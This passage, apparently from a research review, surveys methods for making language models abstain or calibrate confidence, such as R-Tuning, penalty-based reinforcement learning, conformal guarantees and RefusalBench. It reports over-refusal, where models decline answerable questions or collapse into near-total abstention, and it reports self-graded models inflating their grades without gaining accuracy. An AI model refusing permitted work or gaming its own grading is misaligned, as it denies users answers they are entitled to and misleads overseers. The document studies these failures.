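Counting conflicts can't distinguish the two. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each with 100 sound ones. In both groups the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. Developers could end the conflict with a veto or with an *echo*, which makes the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps:

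| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions kept | 95 sound, 45 unsound | 45 sound, 95 unsound |
| Score before and after a veto | +50, then 0 | −50, then 0 |
| Correct self-assessments before and after an echo | 900, then 950 | 900, then 850 |

The veto harms the first group, while the echo improves the self-assessment there. Both effects are reversed in the second group. The veto and the echo both produce complete agreement, so a reward for agreement would score all four outcomes as equally good.

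No study has trained a model for exactly this kind of agreement, but Agolli cites related failures in both directions. Models that review their own answers without outside feedback change right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When models are rewarded based on the grades they give their own work, the grades rise without a matching rise in accuracy. Conflicts between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment can also become more frequent as the agent improves. If the auditor used to miss the problem with the identifiers when assessing its own work and now detects it, it has a new conflict and a better chance of correcting its mistake.

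### Doubt as a reason to check

Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should trigger scrutiny of a conclusion without automatically removing it. In the example, the agent might go on using a disputed conclusion in its own reasoning but verify it before reporting it to anyone. Suppose that verification costs 0.2 points and always detects unsound reasoning, and that reports have the same scores as kept conclusions. For the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, the options compare as follows:

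| What the agent reports | Score for reports |
|---|---|
| All 140, unchecked | 95 − 45 = 50 |
| Only the 39 that its self-assessment approves | 38 − 1 = 37 |
| All 140, after checking each and removing the unsound ones | 95 − 0.2 × 140 = 67 |
| The 39 approved ones unchecked, and the other 101 after checking | 37 + 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 73.8 |

Checking only the disputed conclusions is best because 44% of them are unsound, compared with under 3% of the approved ones. The self-assessment is therefore useful, even though rejecting every conclusion it disputes would do harm. If it were made to always agree with the conclusion, the agent would have no way to decide which reports to check.

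Checking also depends less than the veto on the penalty for mistakes. If an unsound report lost 3 points, the last option would still score 71.8, because the check removes every unsound report among the disputed ones. This holds only for what the agent reports. An unsound conclusion can still do damage if the agent uses it before the check, so the agent should check before taking an irreversible step. The check must also examine the disputed step in a new way, since an agent that repeats its original method is likely to repeat the mistake.

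Agolli proposes giving the self-assessment a veto only if there is evidence that the veto improves the agent's choices among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Developers should also try to give the self-assessment the information it lacks. They could connect it to the signal or give it data on how often the conclusions the agent keeps under challenge have turned out to be sound. Using this track record isn't bootstrapping if someone has compared those conclusions with the facts, which Aisha did not do.

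### Does any model have such a signal?

The argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was *sound*, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured one. Existing probes instead predict whether an answer is *correct*. If the company really did pay the invoice twice, a signal of correctness would support keeping the auditor's conclusion even though the auditor reached it by a bad inference. Conversely, an agent can reason well from a false record and reach a false conclusion. The change-of-mind experiments have the same limitation. They show that a model's confidence in its answer affects whether it gives in to contrary advice, but not that this confidence reflects the quality of its reasoning.

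The argument also assumes that the self-assessment can't use the signal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, provides the best evidence on what models can detect about their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that represents a concept, added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. When he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. The most capable models succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even under the best conditions.

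In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for choosing it. Its answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier internal state and not just on whether the word fits the conversation.

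These results only partly support Agolli's assumption. Models often fail to report what is in their activations, so a useful signal could well be unavailable to self-assessment. But the "bread" experiment shows that some internal information does reach self-assessment, so developers shouldn't assume that an agent is dissociated without testing it. The experiment also concerns whether the model intended a word, and a model can intend what it writes even when its reasoning is bad.

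Agolli suggests testing this directly by changing the signal while keeping the warning the same, then changing the warning's credibility while keeping the signal the same. In a dissociated agent, changing the signal should alter which conclusions it keeps but not its self-assessment. Changing the warning's credibility should alter its self-assessment but, when the signal is strong, not which conclusions it keeps. The test cases would have to include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning, so that researchers could tell whether the signal tracks sound reasoning or correct conclusions.

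Developers can decide whether to use a veto without finding the signal. They can collect conclusions that the agent kept despite a negative self-assessment, have someone examine the reasoning behind each, and count how many are sound. The veto helps if the share of sound conclusions is below the threshold for answering, which depends on how harmful a mistake would be. They would have to repeat the count after further training, because training could change the agent's conclusions or its self-assessments.

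## Can models be trained to withhold answers?

Training can easily make a model output "I don't know" more often, but it is harder to get that answer specifically on the questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Developers have tried training models on examples of refusal, and rewarding them for abstaining or for stating their confidence honestly.

### Learning from examples of refusal

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it trains the model to produce correct answers that it has no way of knowing. To build new training examples, they had the model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. Each new example contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A common variant replaces the answer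 to each missed question with "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but their results on new topics were mixed. They scored how well a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 100 being perfect. On unfamiliar topics from one dataset, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77 with their training method and 64 with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 75 rather than 78.

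The variant that substitutes "I don't know" also makes models refuse questions they can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that it cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%. The paper identifies two causes. Very similar questions can get opposite targets because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. The model's knowledge also changes during training, while the targets stay fixed. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well, it improved on 69% of the questions where it had given the right answer a probability below 0.5. Some of those questions would have kept "I don't know" as their target even after the model could answer them. Zhu and colleagues therefore exclude questions that improve in such a trial run from the refusal examples.

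### Giving abstention a score

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed targets. The model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the scores always reflect what the model can do now. In *reinforced hesitation*, from Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. This turns the threshold rule described earlier into a training signal. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty and tested the copies on difficult maths problems:

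| Penalty for an error (L) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lost only 1 percentage point of right answers. Training with a penalty of 10 removed more errors but also withheld many more right answers. The higher penalty is the better choice only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

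One model can't easily cover the whole range of abstention rates. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt, the abstention rate changed by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. They suggest using the separate models in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing each abstention to a less cautious one. This got 90.0% of the problems right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 calls per problem. Most of the reduction in errors disappeared once the least cautious model had to answer the problems the others had declined.

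### How a penalty can silence a model

On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, then recovered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can happen.

If a model gets so many questions wrong that answering every question loses points on average, training lowers its general tendency to answer. If easy and hard questions share that tendency, the model starts to decline easy questions too. Developers usually add a term called the *KL anchor*, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. But the effects of the reward and the anchor are both multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.001 when *p*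 is 0.001, so neither has much effect once the model almost never answers. By then the average reward has risen from a negative number towards 0, so training appears to be working.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Across 500 easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000.

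The researchers chose the training mixture to cause this problem, and other training data may not cause it. A model that solves 88.6% of problems gains points by answering everything unless the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 7.8, so most of the maths runs with reinforced hesitation probably never met the condition for collapse.

A common training shortcut can also cancel the effect of the penalty a developer chose for wrong answers. Many programs sample a group of responses to each question, subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. After this adjustment, one wrong answer among seven abstentions gets −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, and one right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. The program therefore trains the model as though the penalty were 1, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. If the developer had chosen a penalty of 4.5,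 the threshold should have been 0.82.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the other responses in the group to decide how strongly to encourage abstention. For each question, it calculates the share of attempted answers that were right and adds 1 − 2 × that share to the training signal for abstaining. Abstentions therefore gain 0.67 if one of six attempts is right and lose 0.67 if five are. The threshold stays at 0.5, but the adjustment is larger when the share is further from it. The adjustment is added after dividing by the standard deviation, because changing the reward directly also weakened the signal for right answers and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

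TIAR improved only slightly on fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored higher on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, about as many as expected by chance if the methods were equally good. Average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% with fixed rewards. A smaller version of TIAR's adjustment made both abstention and accuracy much worse, and each result comes from a single training run, so random variation could account for TIAR's improvement.

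### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead require an answer every time and reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. This needs a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The best known is the *Brier score*. If a model states confidence *q*, its penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a 0.7 probability of being right:

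| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the model states confidence *q*, the expected squared penalty is 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

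The Brier score alone also rewards deliberate mistakes. A model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest answer with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 1 point for a right answer. If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's probability. Adding a point doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 0.3 chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, which is still lower than the absurd answer's score of 0.

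Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions paired with sets of paragraphs, and some sets lacked the relevant paragraphs. Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, their method reduced calibration error from 37 percentage points to 3, while accuracy changed little (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other tests, calibration error averaged 21 points, compared with 46 for the model rewarded only for right answers and 40 for the original model. The improvement in calibration therefore carried over only partly, and an average error of 21 points is too large to apply a 0.9 confidence threshold safely.

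To fix collapse, Che and colleagues recommend scoring the model's confidence, awarding more than 1 point for a right answer and applying a threshold only after training. In their mixture of easy and hard questions, this raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's activations rather than its words. But when Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two methods on maths problems, reinforced hesitation scored higher than scoring confidence whenever errors carried a penalty. Scoring confidence seems safer when a model gets many of its training questions wrong, but it doesn't always perform better.

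### Saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user what to do next. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain from unanswerable questions and name the missing information. One of their questions asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. On unanswerable questions, the model received 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that the first had identified what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

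| Model | Right on answerable questions | Needless abstentions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 50% | 23% | 59% | 44% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless abstention | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 68% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
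| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 9% | 52% | 47% |

Abstain-R1 handled unanswerable questions better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but five examples in the prompt produced most of the improvement without any training. Liang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on answerable questions rose, but it rose by 10 points more when they left the unanswerable questions out of training.

Abstain-R1's reward also teaches a model to notice when a question lacks necessary information, which is a different skill from recognizing what the model itself doesn't know. When a question is answerable but the model doesn't know the answer, the reward encourages guessing. A model asked for Kalai's birthday, for example, would lose a point for abstaining but nothing for inventing a date.

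Stating a reason for withholding an answer is especially useful when another program can act on it. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned specialised models in an online shopping company's assistant to report one of four problems to the model coordinating them: an ambiguous request, missing input, an unsupported function or a request meant for another specialist. The coordinator can then ask the user a question or redirect the request. The share of responses that passed the company's checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Only 476 of the 4,000 test requests called for abstention, so better abstention probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

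### Abstention without training to abstain

A method that trains a model to abstain may also make its answers better, and most comparisons mix the two effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated them. They studied TruthRL, which uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and compared it with the original model plus an external filter that withheld its least confident answers. They set the filter so that both systems answered the same share of questions. With semantic entropy as the confidence score, 84.6% of the answers the filter withheld were wrong. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, the original model got 84.3% wrong. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but only because training had improved its answers.

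They therefore trained models only to answer correctly, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and added the filter afterwards. They call this *TAPS*. The table gives error rates among released answers, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Within each row, all systems answered the same share of questions.

| Abstention training method | Its error rate | Original model with semantic entropy filter | TAPS with a probe as filter |
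|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, which adjusts its rewards during training | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than filtering the answers of a model with no extra training. TruthRL was a stronger competitor to TAPS. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That advantage came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

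The clearer benefit of TAPS is that developers can change coverage immediately by moving the filter's threshold. Retraining TruthRL with a reward of −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. A developer who wants to use one model for both greeting cards and visa applications therefore has little reason to build abstention into the model. Work by Nguyen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a small network on a model's internal contributions, which improved decisions without changing the model and also worked on benchmarks the network hadn't seen.

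### Calibration after each stage of training

Training for accuracy can damage the signals that such a filter uses. In the TAPS experiments, this training raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points in every setting tested, but token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. A probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training.

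*Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example responses, can have a similar effect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3 8B through its training and counted confident wrong answers. They made up 0.28% of responses after pretraining, 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.79% after training on human preferences. Answer length stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the increase. These shares are small, but a confidence filter would miss these errors. Developers therefore need to refit the filter and recheck its threshold after every stage of training.

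### Reasons or phrases?

A model that has learned to abstain may do so because it lacks grounds for an answer, or because it has learned to associate certain topics and prompts with "I don't know". Several results suggest that these associations play a large part. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models choose an "Unknown" option when a prompt offers one, even on questions they can answer, and traced this mainly to supervised fine-tuning. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), abstention learned on questions about dates and times transferred poorly to other subjects. Abstain-R1 transferred somewhat better, but abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 59 points on its own test and by only 9 to 10 points on two others.

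More varied training data helps models avoid abstaining unnecessarily. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a probe to choose between answering and abstaining. Trained on examples from one source, the probe wrongly abstained on 27% of questions from an unfamiliar test. When half the examples came from a second source, with the total unchanged, the rate fell to 10%. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) points to another cause of excessive abstention: a model can earn the reward for abstaining just by declining, but it earns the reward for answering only if the answer is right. Its remedy is to add irrelevant text to some answerable examples, so that the model learns to answer despite it.

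Researchers can test whether a model abstains for lack of evidence or out of habit by changing the evidence while keeping the question fixed. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) gives a model the same question several times with progressively more evidence. The model should abstain until the evidence is sufficient, then answer. A model that has only learned which questions sound unanswerable will respond the same way each time. A model trained in the style of R-Tuning often abstained at first, but did not reliably start answering once the evidence was sufficient. A model trained on such sequences switched correctly 80.7% of the time.

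If adding evidence makes the input longer, a model could pass by answering whenever the input is long, so some sequences should add only irrelevant passages. The test should also discredit evidence that the model has already used, as the Mara Ellwood prompts described earlier would. A model that had only learned to associate words like "namesake" with "I don't know" would abstain whichever page the note discredited.

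## What can checks outside the model add?

Moon's external program and TAPS both withheld a model's least confident answers without training it to abstain. Neither provided an upper bound on the error rate of the released answers, and Moon's threshold failed when the questions changed. Some statistical methods for choosing a threshold can provide such a bound under stated conditions. Designers can also write checks for specific reasons to distrust an output, such as a corrupt scan, even when the model is confident.

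### A threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses examples with known answers to limit errors. Suppose an engineer wants the classifier for dogs, wolves and foxes to miss the right label at most 10% of the time. She sets aside 99 labelled photographs that were not used in training. She scores each one as 1 minus the share the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse result. She then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With *n* examples and an error target of α, the cutoff is the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so she uses the 90th smallest score.

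For a new photograph, the program keeps every label that scores at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, it keeps labels with a share of at least 0.20, so the photograph with shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 gets the output "dog or wolf".

This works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the program keeps the correct label. The classifier needn't be accurate or calibrated, although a worse one will produce longer lists. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general limits on how often the list contains the correct label as 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), or 90% and 91% in this example.

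The 90% is an average over many sets of examples and many new photographs, not the probability that "dog or wolf" is right for this one. If four in five photographs were easy, a classifier's lists could contain the right label for 95% of the easy ones and only 70% of the hard ones and still average 90%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes this limitation for topics and types of question, and describes a 2024 method by Cherian and others that aims to make the guarantee hold within subgroups. The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new cases must be statistically interchangeable with the old ones, which they no longer are if users start sending photographs of teapots.

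### Two meanings of a 10% error rate

Free-text answers are harder to handle this way, because a program can't list every wording of the right answer. Researchers therefore often use the held-out questions to set a threshold for abstaining. A "10% error rate" can then mean that the system answers 10% of all questions wrongly, or that 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 100 of those wrong, its error rate is 10% by the first measure and 50% by the second. Some guarantees limit only the first. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the second is more useful, since anyone can see whether the system has answered.

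Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set a limit on the second figure. Their program tries a series of thresholds on held-out questions and counts the errors among the answers that each threshold accepts. It then computes an upper limit on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample, and picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit within the target. One version uses the formula

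upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of accepted answers and δ is the chance that the limit is too low. With δ = 0.05, 10 errors in 200 answers give 0.05 + 0.087, or 13.7%, which fails a 10% target. The same error rate in 2,000 answers gives 7.7%, which passes. An exact binomial calculation is less cautious and gives about 8% for the smaller sample.

Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy as the confidence score. The table shows the exact version's results on a multiple-choice test of common sense, averaged over random splits of the questions:

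| Model | Errors if it answers everything | 10% target: errors among answers | 10% target: questions answered | 5% target: errors among answers | 5% target: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 4.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

For Vicuna at the 5% target, the program found an acceptable threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the table covers only those 14. The proof requires a stricter limit when the program tries many thresholds. The experiments used a shortcut instead, so their error rates are good evidence for the method, but the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

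Some of this abstention is unavoidable. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Kotte that a model with error rate μ must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions to meet a target error rate of α. For Vicuna with a 10% target, the minimum is 0.247/0.9, or 27%, but the program abstained on 87%. The difference arises mainly because the confidence score ranks many wrong answers above right ones, which no choice of threshold can correct.

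Xu and colleagues work in the opposite direction. The developer decides what share of questions to answer, and the method calculates how accurate those answers should be. By Bayes's rule,

accuracy of released answers = share of right answers released × overall accuracy / share of questions answered.

If a model is right on 60% of questions and the threshold releases half of its answers but 75% of its right ones, the accuracy of the released answers is 0.75 × 0.6/0.5 = 90%. A useless score would release only half of the right answers and leave accuracy at 60%. Their own score combines token probabilities with measures of how much the network's stored knowledge changed its activations. It reached an average accuracy of 75.0% across six datasets, so on average a quarter of the released answers were wrong. The calculation treats accuracy on the held-out questions as exact, so when there are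 few questions, the result is closer to an estimate than a strict limit.

### Who decides what counts as an error

A limit on errors can be no more reliable than the labels used to count them. Liu and colleagues studied models that turn questions into SQL, a database query language. Researchers usually grade such a query by running it and a reference query on one database and comparing the results, but two queries with different meanings can return the same table. A search for patients aged 60 or over gives the same list as a search for patients over 60 if no patient is exactly 60.

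Using labels of this kind, Liu and colleagues set a threshold that should have limited wrong answers to 10% of all questions. Two SQL experts who hadn't seen the automatic verdicts judged that one model gave wrong answers to 20.0% of the questions and another to 17.2%. Comparing results on several databases is a stricter check, but the experts judged only 36 to 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, and they found errors in 15 to 18% of the answers it accepted.

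Other automatic graders have similar weaknesses. On free-text trivia, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. A grader like this could pass a wrong birthday, because "He was born on 3 July" and "He was born on 13 July" are very similar sentences.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful sentence wastes the rest. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto apply conformal prediction to the individual claims in a long answer. A program splits the answer into claims, scores how well supported each one is, and deletes those that score at or below a cutoff. Suppose a biography contains four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and only the third is false. This biography needs a cutoff of 0.60, which also deletes the true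 claim that scored 0.50. The engineer works out the cutoff that each of 99 held-out answers needs and uses the 90th smallest for new answers. If the new answers resemble the held-out ones, at least 90% of them will contain no false claims after the deletions.

Deleting claims can't supply missing facts, and it can remove every false claim by leaving the answer empty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on biographies, maths problems and search questions, and found that strict targets often produced empty or useless answers.

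The guarantee also failed when conditions changed. When Chen and colleagues set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered claims written by Qwen3-4B, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in maths. They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the more they replaced, the further that share dropped. Including enough false claims in the held-out answers restored the target rate, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

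Scoring the claims can take little computation. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as large language models. By the paper's estimates, the smallest needed about a thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, used on the same amount of text.

Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. If a program removes "*x* = 4" from a solution and keeps "so *x*² = 16", the reader can't see where 16 came from. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore filters an answer so that the remaining claims are true and coherent.

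When the new cases differ from the held-out ones, the 90% figure no longer supports trusting an answer, even though the answer may be right. This difference is an undercutting defeater for the guarantee. A program that only compares confidence with a cutoff can't detect the difference, so a separate check is needed.

### Designing for defeaters

Philosophers of technology have proposed that designers plan for such discoveries by listing the ways a system can go wrong, as engineers already do for machinery, and giving users information that would expose each failure. The proposal is meant to solve *epistemic dependence*, in which users have no practical way to check an output independently of the system that produced it. Transparency alone doesn't remove this dependence. Someone who knows that a program decides by tossing a coin fully understands how it works but still can't tell whether its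 answer is right.

Designers have to make sure that a defeater reaches the person deciding, in time and in a usable form. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the ship's identification system, so it picked up an aircraft at an Iranian base and tagged the airliner as military. A warning about the range would have undercut the tag. The commercial flight schedule and the altitude readings, which showed the plane climbing, would have rebutted it. The crew had both, but they missed the flight in the schedule, partly because of confusion over time zones, and the altitude readings were on a screen far from the one showing the flight path.

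#### The Dutch tax agency's risk classifier

In 2013 the Dutch tax agency began using an algorithm that labelled some benefit applications as potentially fraudulent. Officials decided whom to investigate, but managers had deliberately arranged for them to see only the label at that stage, without any reasons for it. The algorithm wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

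The system could have shown officials several kinds of defeater:

| What may have gone wrong | Undercutting defeater | Rebutting defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is sometimes inaccurate | Its score is very uncertain or depends on an irrelevant detail | Other records show that the applicant has lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years |
| Fraudsters have changed their methods | The label depends on a pattern that no longer holds | The applicant uses a nearby childcare provider, and fraudsters now avoid those |
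| The algorithm lacks relevant facts | | The childcare provider confirms the applicant's account |
| The algorithm is biased | Changing only the applicant's nationality removes the label | |

The nationality test is better described as an undercutting defeater, although the original proposal treats it as a rebutting one. The test shows that the label depends on nationality, but it does not show whether the application is honest.

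Some failures are harder to plan for, such as a system built to predict criminality from faces. It relies on a correlation with no causal basis, which designers can discover only by consulting the science before they build the system. Rebutting evidence also has to be independent of the algorithm. If the algorithm already uses an applicant's address history, an official who treats that history as new evidence counts it twice.

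Defeaters also take time to read, and an official who sees only undercutting ones learns that the label is unreliable but not what to decide. The suggestions in the table came after the scandal, so we don't know how many wrongful investigations they would have prevented.

### Looking for support in the training data

A program can check for one undercutter automatically, which is that the training data contain nothing like the new input. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, built this check into what they call an *epistemic classifier*. It runs an ordinary neural network and records the activations at a few layers. At each of these layers, it finds the training examples whose activations lie within a set distance of the new input's and collects their labels. The network's prediction then gets one of three verdicts:

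| Labels of nearby training examples | Verdict on the prediction "dog" |
|---|---|
| Only "dog", at every chosen layer | I know |
| "Dog" and "wolf" | I may know |
| Only "wolf", or no nearby examples at one of the layers | I don't know |

The program accepts a prediction only if the verdict is "I know". A photograph of a teapot should have no close neighbours, so the program would reject "dog" even if the network gave it a share of 0.95. If the distance used to define neighbours is too small, no input has any and every verdict is "I don't know". If it is too large, every input has neighbours with every label and every verdict is "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that produced the most "I know" verdicts on held-out data.

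They compared this check with a threshold on the network's largest softmax share, using ordinary images and *adversarial* ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors:

| Images | Threshold: accepted | Threshold: right among accepted | Neighbours: accepted | Neighbours: right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62.2% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial digits | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0% | |
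| Traffic signs | 46.6% | 100% | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial traffic signs | 63.1% | 6.4% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The two methods performed about equally well on ordinary images, so checking for neighbours helped mainly under attack. The neighbour check still accepted 14% of the altered traffic signs and was wrong about nearly all of those. It was also very cautious with ordinary digits, and the network would have been right on 90.7% of those it withheld.

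The program has to store the training data and search it for every new input, which takes a lot of memory and computation for large datasets and wide layers. Closeness between activations may also not match closeness in meaning, especially in early layers. Both problems would be severe for a language model trained on much of the web.

### Testing whether the evidence matters

Language models often answer from retrieved documents, which can be flawed. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models notice such flaws without an outside check. It took questions and sources that leading models handled correctly and altered them in 176 ways, introducing ambiguity, contradictions, missing facts, false premises, the wrong level of detail or a request for an opinion. Some changes were mild enough that the model should still have answered. For the rest, it had to refuse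 and pick the right reason from a list.

The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did this correctly in 73.0% of cases with a single document. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for refusal, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable cases. Models often gave missing information as the reason for refusing, whatever the actual flaw was. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

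The way Muhamed and colleagues built the test also shows why a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. They had four models write altered questions and check both their own and one another's. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own single-document cases and 82.1% of other models'. Claude 4 Sonnet, however, judged its own cases more harshly.

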